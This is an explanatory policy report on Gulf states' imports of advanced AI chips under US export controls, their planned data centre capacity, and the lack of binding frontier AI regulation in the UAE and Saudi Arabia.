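# Advanced AI chips in the Gulf states: import access, the absence of frontier AI regulation, and how restrictions are received

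## AI chips, export licences and frontier AI regulation

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are buying large numbers of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. US companies design most of these chips, and US export law governs who may receive them and on what terms. As of early December 2026, all three states have US approval to import the chips in quantity. As far as public sources show, none has a binding law for the most capable AI models. Some proposals would make access to chips depend on AI safety rules.

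The main Gulf buyers and investors all have ties to their governments:

- G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company.
- Core42 is G42's computing subsidiary.
- MGX is Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund.
- Humain is Saudi Arabia's AI company, which the Public Investment Fund (the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund) and the oil company Saudi Aramco own.
- QAI is Qatar's state-owned AI company.

### What the chips do and who designs them

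Modern AI models are neural networks, which mostly multiply and add large grids of numbers. Advanced AI chips do many of these calculations in parallel. Nvidia designs the Blackwell Ultra, a graphics processing unit (GPU) with 208 billion transistors, 288 gigabytes of fast memory and 640 units that each multiply small grids in a single instruction. It sells the chip in the GB300, which joins two of these GPUs to one general-purpose processor. A standard GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs.

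Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, using a very large body of data. A single chip is far from enough to train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. Nvidia says one Blackwell Ultra has enough memory to run a model with somewhat more than 300 billion weights, but training needs extra memory for intermediate results. Time is the harder limit, since a job that takes 100,000 chips three months would take one chip 25,000 years.

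That number of chips is realistic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. At up to 1,400 watts each, 100,000 Blackwell Ultras draw up to 140 megawatts before cooling, which is why data centre announcements usually give size in megawatts or gigawatts. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. That is about a million Blackwell Ultras at the 8-bit speeds Nvidia publishes. Running a finished model for users also takes chips.

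Few companies design such chips. Epoch AI's sales data cover six: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States, and Huawei and Cambricon in China. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, partly because of software. Developers have written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, for nearly two decades, and each new generation of its chips still runs the old code. A buyer who switches to another company's chips has to adapt that code or abandon it.

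Nvidia does not manufacture the Blackwell Ultra, however. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does that.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Abu Dhabi

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which goods, software and technology need US permission to move, depending on the destination and user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export licence is BIS's permission for a transaction.

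The regulations still apply after a chip's first shipment. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", passing it to a new user within the same country is a "transfer (in-country)", and either can need its own licence. The US authorities can therefore restrict the resale or transfer of a server in Abu Dhabi long after the buyer has paid for it. Their main concern is diversion, which occurs when a chip is passed to a user or country not authorised to have it.

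A chip made in Taiwan might seem to lie outside all this. The foreign direct product rule brings it in. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an advanced chip made abroad can fall under the EAR by either of two routes:

- the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, such as design software;
- the chip comes from a plant that is itself the product of certain US technology or software, or from a plant with an essential piece of equipment of that kind.

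The rule can apply to a product that contains no US parts and never passes through the United States, according to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The November 2024 version covered chips bound for listed groups of countries, or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a country under a US arms embargo. BIS later extended the rule worldwide and kept that scope in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip covered by the rule stays under US jurisdiction after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

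Many items under the EAR can move without a licence, and whether a particular chip needs one depends on its performance, destination, recipient and use. The EAR sort destination countries into Country Groups. Group A:5 covers close partners, D:4 countries of missile concern, and D:5 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A country can be in several groups at once. Until July 2026, the UAE was in Group B, which made it eligible for some simplified procedures, and also in D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concern) and D:4, which excluded it from others.

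These country groups are older than the AI boom. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to countries in D:1 (national security concern), D:4 and D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar among the countries covered, even though none of the three was under an arms embargo. BIS's stated policy was to presume approval of their applications, except for companies with a headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. For shipments to China, it presumed denial. Case-by-case review falls between these two policies, and under it BIS does not commit to either answer in advance.

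Exporters can also ship some goods without applying for a licence. A licence exception is a standing permission in the EAR that an exporter may use if the transaction meets its conditions. For example, the Strategic Trade Authorization exception lets some recipients in the UAE receive thermal imaging cameras for data centre security. BIS can also lift the licence requirement itself for named recipients, as it did for advanced chips in its July 2026 Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule moved the UAE into A:5 but kept the chip licence requirement there, except for approved entities (government agencies and companies that BIS has accepted). G42 and Core42 are approved for chips only and may not use Strategic Trade Authorization for other goods.

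A Taiwanese manufacturer or an Emirati data centre would obey US export rules mostly because it needs more US technology. BIS can place a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to it, and can also tighten the rules for a whole country.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

The EAR need a number to separate advanced AI chips from ordinary ones. That number is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) defines as follows, adding up the results for all processing units on the chip:

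**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate computations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Manufacturers count this as two operations in their datasheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, one can get the same result by multiplying the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

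The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a raw count of operations would make the same chip look far more powerful at 4 bits than at 16. Multiplying by the bit length puts the formats on one scale. If the formats still give different results, the highest one counts. The EAR uses only the figure for "dense" grids of numbers and ignores the extra speed some chips reach by skipping zeros in "sparse" ones.

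Nvidia's published figures give these values:

| Chip and number format | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | Speed × bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper generation (H100, H200), 8-bit | 2,000 | 8 | 16,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 8-bit | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 |

The Blackwell Ultra's TPP is therefore 60,000, which is 12.5 times the 4,800 threshold for the main control on data centre chips. A second test covers smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. Without it, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from a larger number of weaker chips.

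Other rules also use TPP. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, while the Blackwell Ultra exceeds them. The rule limits bandwidth as well because TPP measures only arithmetic, and a chip cannot use its full speed when it has to wait for data from its memory.

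BIS also adds up the TPP of many chips when it regulates remote access, the use of chips in a data centre over a network. Customers who rent computing power never take possession of a chip, and BIS had earlier advised that such services fell outside the EAR, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Since November 2026, chips have required a licence if they are for data centres that give companies with a headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's calculation that this is about 750 H100s, and the table gives the same result. The threshold equals only 200 Blackwell Ultras, slightly fewer than three GB300 racks contain.

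### What frontier regulation consists of

TPP describes hardware, so a chip has the same TPP whether it runs a weather forecast or trains a frontier model. Frontier regulation means binding rules aimed at frontier models, with a body that can enforce them. "AI regulation" is broader and also covers data protection, deepfakes, copyright and the use of AI in hiring or medicine, so a country can have many AI rules without having any frontier regulation.

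One can check whether a country has frontier AI regulation by looking for five elements. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a version of each.

| Element | What the rules have to settle | The EU's AI Act, as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Which models and developers have duties | Presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations |
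| Required testing | What the developer must check, and when | Model evaluations, including adversarial testing |
| Incident reporting | Which failures the developer must report, and to whom | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| Security of model weights | How the developer must protect the model against theft | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Enforcer | Who can investigate, order changes and punish | The European Commission, which can impose fines |

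The first element links the models to the chips. At full 8-bit speed, 100,000 Blackwell Ultras would perform 10²⁵ operations in under six hours. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, but any operator with a cluster of that size could cross the EU's threshold within days. A government that knows where the large clusters are therefore knows roughly who can train a model that such a law would cover.

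Weights need protection because anyone who copies them has the finished model without paying for the training, and can try to strip out its safeguards. A data centre that runs a model normally holds a copy of its weights, so protecting them matters even in a country that only hosts foreign frontier models and trains none itself. An enforcer most clearly separates regulation from a statement of principles. A national AI charter may call for testing and transparency, but developers remain free to ignore it if no authority can demand the test results.

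### Two aims of a chip restriction

Governments can restrict chips for two different purposes: to keep computing power from a rival state, or to make AI development safer no matter who is doing it.

US rules have mostly pursued the first. BIS justified its January 2026 rule on China by citing the need to maintain US technological superiority. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is meant to hinder companies based in "countries of concern" from training advanced "SI" models ("Super Intelligence", the term that US government documents now use for AI). The harms BIS lists in that rule include weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, which also worry people who work on AI safety. But the restriction depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters. The rule does not require a Gulf or American company that trains an equally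 capable model on the same chips to test it.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, came somewhat closer to the second aim. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule as offering chips and models to those who accepted certain "safety and security mitigations". The rule also placed a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning those whose weights are unpublished. This control overlapped with one of the five elements of frontier regulation, though it limited only where the weights could go. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

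The two aims create different obligations for a Gulf buyer. The first requires it to screen its customers, guard its buildings, account for its chips and keep Chinese companies from using them beyond the permitted amount. Under its July 2026 rule, BIS must weigh US national security and foreign policy interests when deciding whether to approve a company in the UAE, including the company's compliance capabilities and track record. The stated criteria do not include how the company tests its models. The second aim would require the buyer to evaluate models before release and report failures, and its government would probably have to pass a law and set up an authority to apply it.

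Meeting the conditions of chip export licences does not satisfy the requirements of frontier AI regulation, or vice versa. A company could account for every chip and still release a dangerous, untested model, and a state with a strict frontier law could still lose chips to smugglers. The two overlap most in the security of model weights, since theft both gives a rival the model and puts it beyond its developer's control. Otherwise, they require different concessions. Licence conditions mainly limit a Gulf state's dealings with other countries, above all China, while frontier regulation would change its domestic law and bind state-owned companies.

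## How much computing power the Gulf states are buying and who uses it

Gulf companies plan AI data centres totalling 5 gigawatts (GW) in Abu Dhabi and more than 6 GW in Saudi Arabia. Only a small part of this capacity exists. After a company announces a project, it can take years for the US government to authorise the chips, for the chips to arrive and for the operator to switch them on. The table shows how far each state had got by early December 2026.

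| | Announced | Authorised | Delivered | Switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent for G42 (November 2025); licence-free purchases by G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 | A first batch by May 2026, quantity unpublished | First 200 megawatts (MW) of Stargate UAE due by the end of 2026, start not confirmed |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 (Humain) | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent for Humain (November 2025) | No public figure | No public figure |
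| Qatar | No comparable chip figure | US approval in November 2026 | No public figure | No public figure |

### Converting megawatts into chips

Developers usually announce power, while US authorisations count chips. An order that Humain placed with Nvidia in October 2026 gives both. According to EnterpriseAM, a business news service, it covers up to 84 MW and about 27,000 chips in two parts:

- 14 MW for about 6,000 Blackwell Ultras, due in the last quarter of 2026. That is 2.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip.
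- 70 MW for about 21,000 chips of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, from mid-2027. That is 3.3 kW per chip.

At these rates, 1 GW can power roughly 300,000 to 430,000 chips. A Blackwell Ultra draws at most 1.4 kW, and the rest goes to other processors, networking and, depending on how the developer counts, cooling. Epoch AI estimates a whole facility's needs by multiplying the chips' own power by 2.5, which gives 3.5 kW per Blackwell Ultra and about 290,000 chips per GW. It is rarely clear whether an announced capacity covers the computers alone or the whole site, so any conversion from power to chips could be off by a third or more.

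Newer chips use more power, but their computing power has grown faster than their power use, so a megawatt of capacity that an operator fills with chips in 2028 will provide considerably more computing power than one it fills today. For Stargate UAE, Epoch AI's projections imply about 1,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt in the first phase and 2,200 in the later ones.

### The UAE: one gigawatt under way, four on paper

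The UAE-US AI Campus is a 5 GW master plan led by G42. Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. News reports often confuse the two. The other 4 GW are still only planned, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), an opinion article in The National by the adviser Andrea Zanon.

Construction of even the first gigawatt is at an early stage. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) describes satellite images from November 2025 that show two partly built 100 MW buildings and no clear sign of others. By August 2026 workers had enclosed both and were installing equipment, an executive of Khazna Data Centers, the G42 subsidiary building them, said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). A promotional article in the same newspaper, *Inside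 the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), had said they would be completed in the third quarter. In November an industry report expected them to start operating in the fourth quarter, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*.

Epoch AI's page, updated on 23 November, still put the site's current computing power at zero and projected 200 MW for December. But the page's latest image was a year old, so the zero is weak evidence of what has happened there since.

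On 9 May 2026 the Emirati ambassador to the United States, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that a first batch of chips had arrived in the UAE and more were on the way, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He did not give a quantity. A much smaller data centre that opened in July in the emirate of Ras Al Khaimah already rents out computing on Nvidia's B200 chips, Al Bayan reports.

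The November 2025 authorisation would not have filled the 200 MW first phase. It let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, EnterpriseAM reports. Those chips would need about 80 MW if each "GB300" means one GPU, or about 160 MW if it means Nvidia's two-GPU module. Epoch AI estimates the full 200 MW at 253,000 H100-equivalents, which works out at about 100,000 Blackwell Ultras.

G42 and Core42 have not needed individual licences since July 2026, but the building schedule would require far more chips than earlier reports described. Epoch AI cites reported export agreements under which G42, Oracle or both could acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, roughly enough for 200 to 330 MW. According to Al Bayan, the project's target after the first phase is another 250 MW every quarter, or 1 GW a year. On that schedule, Stargate UAE would reach 1 GW in late 2027 and the campus would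 reach 5 GW around the end of 2031. Epoch AI's median estimate for the first gigawatt is January 2028, assuming eight more buildings go up largely in parallel.

Cost estimates for the two projects also get mixed up. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, said the 5 GW campus would cost more than $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion for the first gigawatt alone, and at that price five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion. The minister's figure therefore probably covers only Stargate UAE.

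Electricity is less of an obstacle than in the United States, where new data centres can wait years for a grid connection, but the UAE still needs to build new power plants. Zanon calculates that, at full load, Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, and the full campus would increase national electricity consumption by a quarter. State-backed companies are building a solar and battery project that will supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centres. Together these could supply Stargate UAE but less than half of the full campus.

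### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain aims for 1.7 GW of data centre capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Its October order for 84 MW of chips equals 5% of the 2027 target and less than 3% of the 2030 target. According to *U.S. clears export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips*, by the component distributor IBS Electronics, Humain's longer-term plan includes up to 600,000 Nvidia chips and a 500 MW data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI.

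Construction figures make Humain's 2027 target of 1.7 GW look out of reach. The report that Al Bayan cites puts all data centres under construction in Saudi Arabia, for all developers and purposes, at 485.9 MW. Even if Humain owned all of them and finished on time, it would have less than a third of its target. The property company JLL finds 2.2 GW under construction across the Middle East, compared with about 1.2 GW for the six Gulf states in the report Al Bayan cites, but the two cover different areas and may define "under construction" differently.

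Financing is also at an early stage. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million), Arab News reports. Humain will spend part of this on chips for about 25 MW and the rest on substations and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. It hopes to sign customers first and borrow against their contracts, which would make it less dependent on its two state-controlled owners. Aramco had just paid $2.6 billion in cash as part of its purchase of 49% of the company. Jesse Marks, a consultant on the region, told EnterpriseAM that the deal could show that the kingdom is coordinating its energy, finance and technology institutions to support one industry. Marks added that a more cautious reading is that Humain is struggling to attract private money.

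Al Bayan's report gives only one construction figure for Qatar, 51.2 MW of data centres of all kinds. That capacity could run about 15,000 to 22,000 AI chips if QAI and others used all of it for them. The United States approved exports to Qatar only in November 2026, so large deliveries by early December are unlikely.

### Compared with the United States and the world

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) puts the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Customs records suggest that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the US share applies to the worldwide total, the United States has about 11 million H100-equivalents. All other countries, including the Gulf states, share the 18% that is in neither the United States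 nor China.

| | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| World | Over 15 million | January 2026 |
| United States (72% of the world figure) | About 11 million | January 2026 |
| OpenAI, all locations | 1.7 million | End of 2025 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 253,000 | Projected for December 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, full 1 GW | 2.02 million | Projected for January 2028 |

A finished Stargate UAE would have somewhat more computing power than OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025. The figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

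By then the rest of the world will have more computing power too. The number of AI chips in data centres, about 20 million in July 2026, is likely to double roughly every nine months, according to a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. If total computing power grows at the same rate from January 2026, it will reach about 95 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and Stargate UAE will have about 2% of it. The share would be smaller if each new chip is more powerful than the last. The first phase alone would have been under 2% of even the January 2026 total.

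These shares of the world's computing power are small but large for a country of the UAE's size, and they would be concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI estimates that AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, so a 5 GW campus would be a major site by current standards.

### Who operates the chips and who rents them

One company can own an AI data centre's buildings, another can own the chips, and a third can use them. At Stargate UAE, Khazna is putting up the buildings. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and lists OpenAI as the user. An Emirati company can therefore own a large cluster while an American company decides which models run on it.

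G42 was originally due to receive only roughly 20% of the chips in the US-UAE agreement, and US officials had discussed cutting off its direct access, according to a July 2025 Wall Street Journal report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). The July 2026 rule cleared G42 and Core42, and also gave eight US companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon and xAI, licence-free status for their UAE projects. Microsoft plans to spend more than $7.9 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the country between 2026 and 2029. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that in October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and others about the campus.

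Humain has similarly set aside 50 MW of its 84 MW order for a US client it has not named. The first 14 MW of the remaining 34 MW will go to Humain's own cloud service. At Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea coast, Humain is developing a campus with the Saudi company DataVolt, which will own and operate it. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW there from late 2027, half of the capacity now under construction.

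There is also local demand. Aramco plans to use Humain's services throughout its operations. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. Al Otaiba said the campus could serve a much wider market, roughly half the world's population. No public breakdown shows how much capacity each group will get.

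Relying on American tenants is risky even for Gulf data centre owners who have export licences. In November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax US companies that build data centres abroad, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). Such a tax could leave Gulf owners with fewer customers for the chips they are allowed to import. Ammar Alali, who runs the Saudi cooling company Strataphy, told the newspaper that limits on US infrastructure suppliers abroad would be good news for his firm, but Strataphy only cools data centres and does not have to find tenants for them.

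### Do the Gulf states train frontier models?

The Gulf will soon have enough hardware to train a frontier model. The first phase of Stargate UAE should hold about 100,000 Blackwell Ultras, close to the scale of the GPT-6 Astra training run. But Gulf developers are mostly building much smaller models.

Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute (TII) tried to compete at the frontier with its Falcon models. In Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026), Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the council that oversees TII, said it has since moved towards smaller, specialised models. He argued that 70% to 80% of what businesses need does not require an extremely large model. The Falcon-H1 family runs from 500 million to 34 billion weights, and later experiments went down to 90 million. The largest Falcon-H1 model would take up less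 than half of the memory on a single Blackwell Ultra.

Other Emirati models include Jais, from Core42, and K2 Think, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In Saudi Arabia, Humain develops an Arabic-language model. These models can be useful to governments and companies that want to control their own systems or need good Arabic, but none is known to match the leading American models. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train the frontier models listed in Epoch AI's database, according to an August 2026 analysis by the writer Dror Poleg.

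Al Bannai, an Emirati official, described a policy of adopting the best closed models from abroad while building open-source ones at home. Al Olama, another Emirati official, expects a few models to dominate the market but argues that governments or private companies can still create foundational models.

Who uses the computing power affects whom a frontier law in the Gulf would cover. Today the law's duties on model developers would fall mainly on foreign companies, above all OpenAI. Its security rules could also apply to G42 and Humain because they host foreign models. The developer duties would fall on a Gulf company too if it took over a cluster the size of Stargate UAE's first phase to train its own models.

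### War damage and the redesign of the campus

After American and Israeli strikes on Iran in early 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host US forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published in September. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit the Bahrain site because it helped provide intelligence to the US military.

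The strikes in the UAE caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply. Six months later, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal. In September AWS said it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones. A global cloud company can usually move work to data centres elsewhere, but Marks pointed out that a government running banking or public services on its own machines has fewer places to move those services.

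Khazna says all its data centres kept running through the war. An executive of a state AI company also said work on Stargate UAE never stopped, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers, but progress on the first two buildings supports their claims. The wider market slowed, however. Al Bayan's report found that the Gulf added little data centre capacity in 2026 and gave geopolitical disruption as a reason.

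In April Iran's armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and was attacked during the war. Reuters' sources said the UAE would probably replace the single 5 GW campus with a network of data centres around the country, though the first phase would continue with some added protection. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains in the north and east. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the project's specifics.

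Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned in October that AI facilities across the region could become targets if fighting resumed.

Splitting the campus into several smaller sites would make it harder to destroy but more expensive, since every site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so smaller sites would be better for running finished models for users than for training new ones.

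## What AI rules the UAE and Saudi Arabia have and what they lack

Companies that use AI in the UAE and Saudi Arabia must follow many rules, mostly on personal data, cybersecurity and particular industries such as banking and healthcare. But neither state has a general AI law or is known to have a bill for one. The closest things to frontier regulation are a Saudi policy that may still be a draft and a safety framework that G42 adopted voluntarily.

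### The UAE: a new authority but no AI law

The law firm CMS's guide, *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, lists no dedicated AI law in force or in preparation. Some federal laws do affect AI, including a 2018 law that creates temporary licences for trying out new AI products and a 2021 cybercrime law that creates liability for unauthorised access and misuse of data. Prosecutors could probably use the cybercrime law against someone who stole a model's weights, but that is different from requiring the developer to guard them.

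A third law, on personal data, took effect in January 2022 but still lacks working enforcement. By June 2026 the government had not issued the regulations that would settle basic matters such as when a company must report a data breach, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Nor had it clearly named an authority to supervise private companies. A frontier AI law could face similar delays, so its adoption alone would not show that it was being enforced.

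The UAE also has an AI charter from June 2024. It covers safety, human oversight, transparency and accountability, but it is not binding.

On 14 June 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a federal authority for AI and data. It combines the national AI office, the digital government section of the telecoms regulator and a data office that had never become fully operational. Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, chairs the authority, which reports to the Cabinet. It can propose legislation and set standards, so it would be the natural body to draft a law on frontier AI.

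According to a commentary on Mondaq, the authority may not yet be able to regulate private companies. Its announced mandate mostly concerns the federal government: managing official data, running national data platforms and making sure that federal bodies comply with its standards. It could therefore set rules for a ministry's chatbot, but it has no known power to demand test results from G42 or OpenAI. Companies that sell AI to the government may face new requirements sooner, through procurement contracts.

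The authority also has to promote AI. Its tasks include increasing the digital economy's share of national output, and in April 2026 the Cabinet set a target of moving half of federal government services and operations to AI agents within two years. Strict testing rules could slow that work, but the government also has a reason to want agents tested, because it would be among the first to suffer if it relied on them so heavily and they failed.

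Abu Dhabi, where G42 and Stargate UAE are located, has its own Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which CMS says oversees AI integration and ethics. But none of the laws CMS lists requires developers to test a frontier model before release, so the council has no such requirement to enforce.

Dubai is trying to remove regulatory obstacles. In October 2026 a government foundation opened an "AI Sandbox" where companies can test products in real conditions with advice from regulators. The relevant authorities may also grant exemptions from existing rules, according to WAM's *Dubai Future Foundation launches AI Sandbox* (2026). The sandbox is for applications in fields such as education, transport and healthcare, and its results could inform later rules for those uses. It does not cover the training of frontier models.

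### Personal data rules in Dubai's financial centre

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own data protection law, has the UAE's most detailed AI rules. Its data protection commissioner already issues decisions and sanctions, according to Morgan Lewis. Regulation 10 of the DIFC's data protection rules covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data. If such a system is used for high-risk processing, its deployer or operator must appoint an officer to oversee it.

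In November 2026 a DIFC advisory committee proposed an AI Adequacy Protocol to build on this regulation. Akin's *DIFC Proposes AI Adequacy Protocol Shaping AI Governance And Opens Stakeholder Survey* (2026) explains how it would sort AI systems into three tiers. Each system would get one to three points on each of four factors, which the DIFC would then weight and combine:

- the number of people whose data the system processes;
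- how much its decisions affect them;
- how autonomously it acts;
- how sensitive the data are.

A score below 6 would put a system in the Standard tier, 6 to 9 in Enhanced and 10 or more in Critical. Any system that makes legally significant automated decisions would also be Critical. Organisations could start certification for a Standard system by filing their own declaration. Critical systems would need continuous monitoring, quarterly performance figures and defined points at which a human must intervene.

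None of the four factors measures how capable the model is. Suppose a small laboratory uses a model that could help someone design a pathogen. The model processes few people's data, none of it sensitive, acts only when a person asks, and makes no important decisions about anyone. With equal weights, it would score 4, the minimum. A much weaker model that decides on bank loans could be in the Critical tier. This scoring is sensible for protecting personal data, but it would be a poor way to identify frontier models.

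The Protocol would also put ultimate accountability on whoever directs a system's use, while frontier regulation places its main duties on the model's developer. It would apply only to personal data processed within the DIFC, so it would not cover Stargate UAE, which is in another emirate, unless one of its users came under DIFC rules.

One part of the proposal could still be useful for frontier regulation. Companies with certain foreign credentials, such as the EU's CE marking or Singapore's AI Verify, could ask the DIFC to recognise those credentials, and would then have to meet only the requirements they don't cover. At least one Emirati regulator is therefore considering using foreign AI standards, which would be quicker than writing a full set of its own.

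### Saudi Arabia: rules for everyone, with little binding force

Saudi Arabia has put most AI policy under one body, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA). CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* finds no AI-specific law and no formal process to pass one. SDAIA's many guidelines are binding only where they are linked to an enforceable law, such as the personal data law. SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles describe it as the "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority", according to Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia*, but CMS says that in practice it mainly enforces the data protection law.

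Two SDAIA documents from 2026 go further than the earlier principles.

SDAIA published Saudi Arabia's National AI Risk Management Framework in April, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* gives 14 July as the date of adoption. The framework addresses all government and private organisations in the kingdom, including developers, and explicitly covers large language models. Organisations are to describe each system, list and rate its risks, choose safeguards and keep monitoring the results.

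The US International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT* described a draft of the framework as containing "compliance requirements". But the consultancy DGA Group, in *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (late July 2026), calls the framework non-binding and expects binding rules to follow in time. DGA's reading fits better with what CMS says about the legal force of SDAIA guidance. The framework also contains no model-testing rules, so a company that followed it fully would still have to decide which tests to run and what result was good enough.

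Its scoring method poorly suits the risks that frontier regulation usually targets. An organisation rates a risk's likelihood and impact on separate four-level scales, then multiplies the two ratings. The table shows how the method scores a risk with the highest impact, "catastrophic", which includes threats to public safety.

| Likelihood per year | Score for a catastrophic impact | Resulting risk level |
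|---|---|---|
| Rare (under 1%) | 1 × 4 = 4 | Medium |
| Unlikely (1–10%) | 2 × 4 = 8 | High |
| Likely (10–50%) | 3 × 4 = 12 | High |
| Near-certain (50% or more) | 4 × 4 = 16 | Catastrophic |

A one-in-200 yearly chance of a disaster is therefore a "medium" risk. The framework's worked example, a government office that uses a language model to draft internal reports, lists eight risks, all rated medium. The organisation may accept a risk within agreed limits if it reviews it regularly. That is reasonable for an office tool, but even a very small yearly chance of disaster may be unacceptable for a model that could help with a biological attack, and people outside the organisation would bear the harm.

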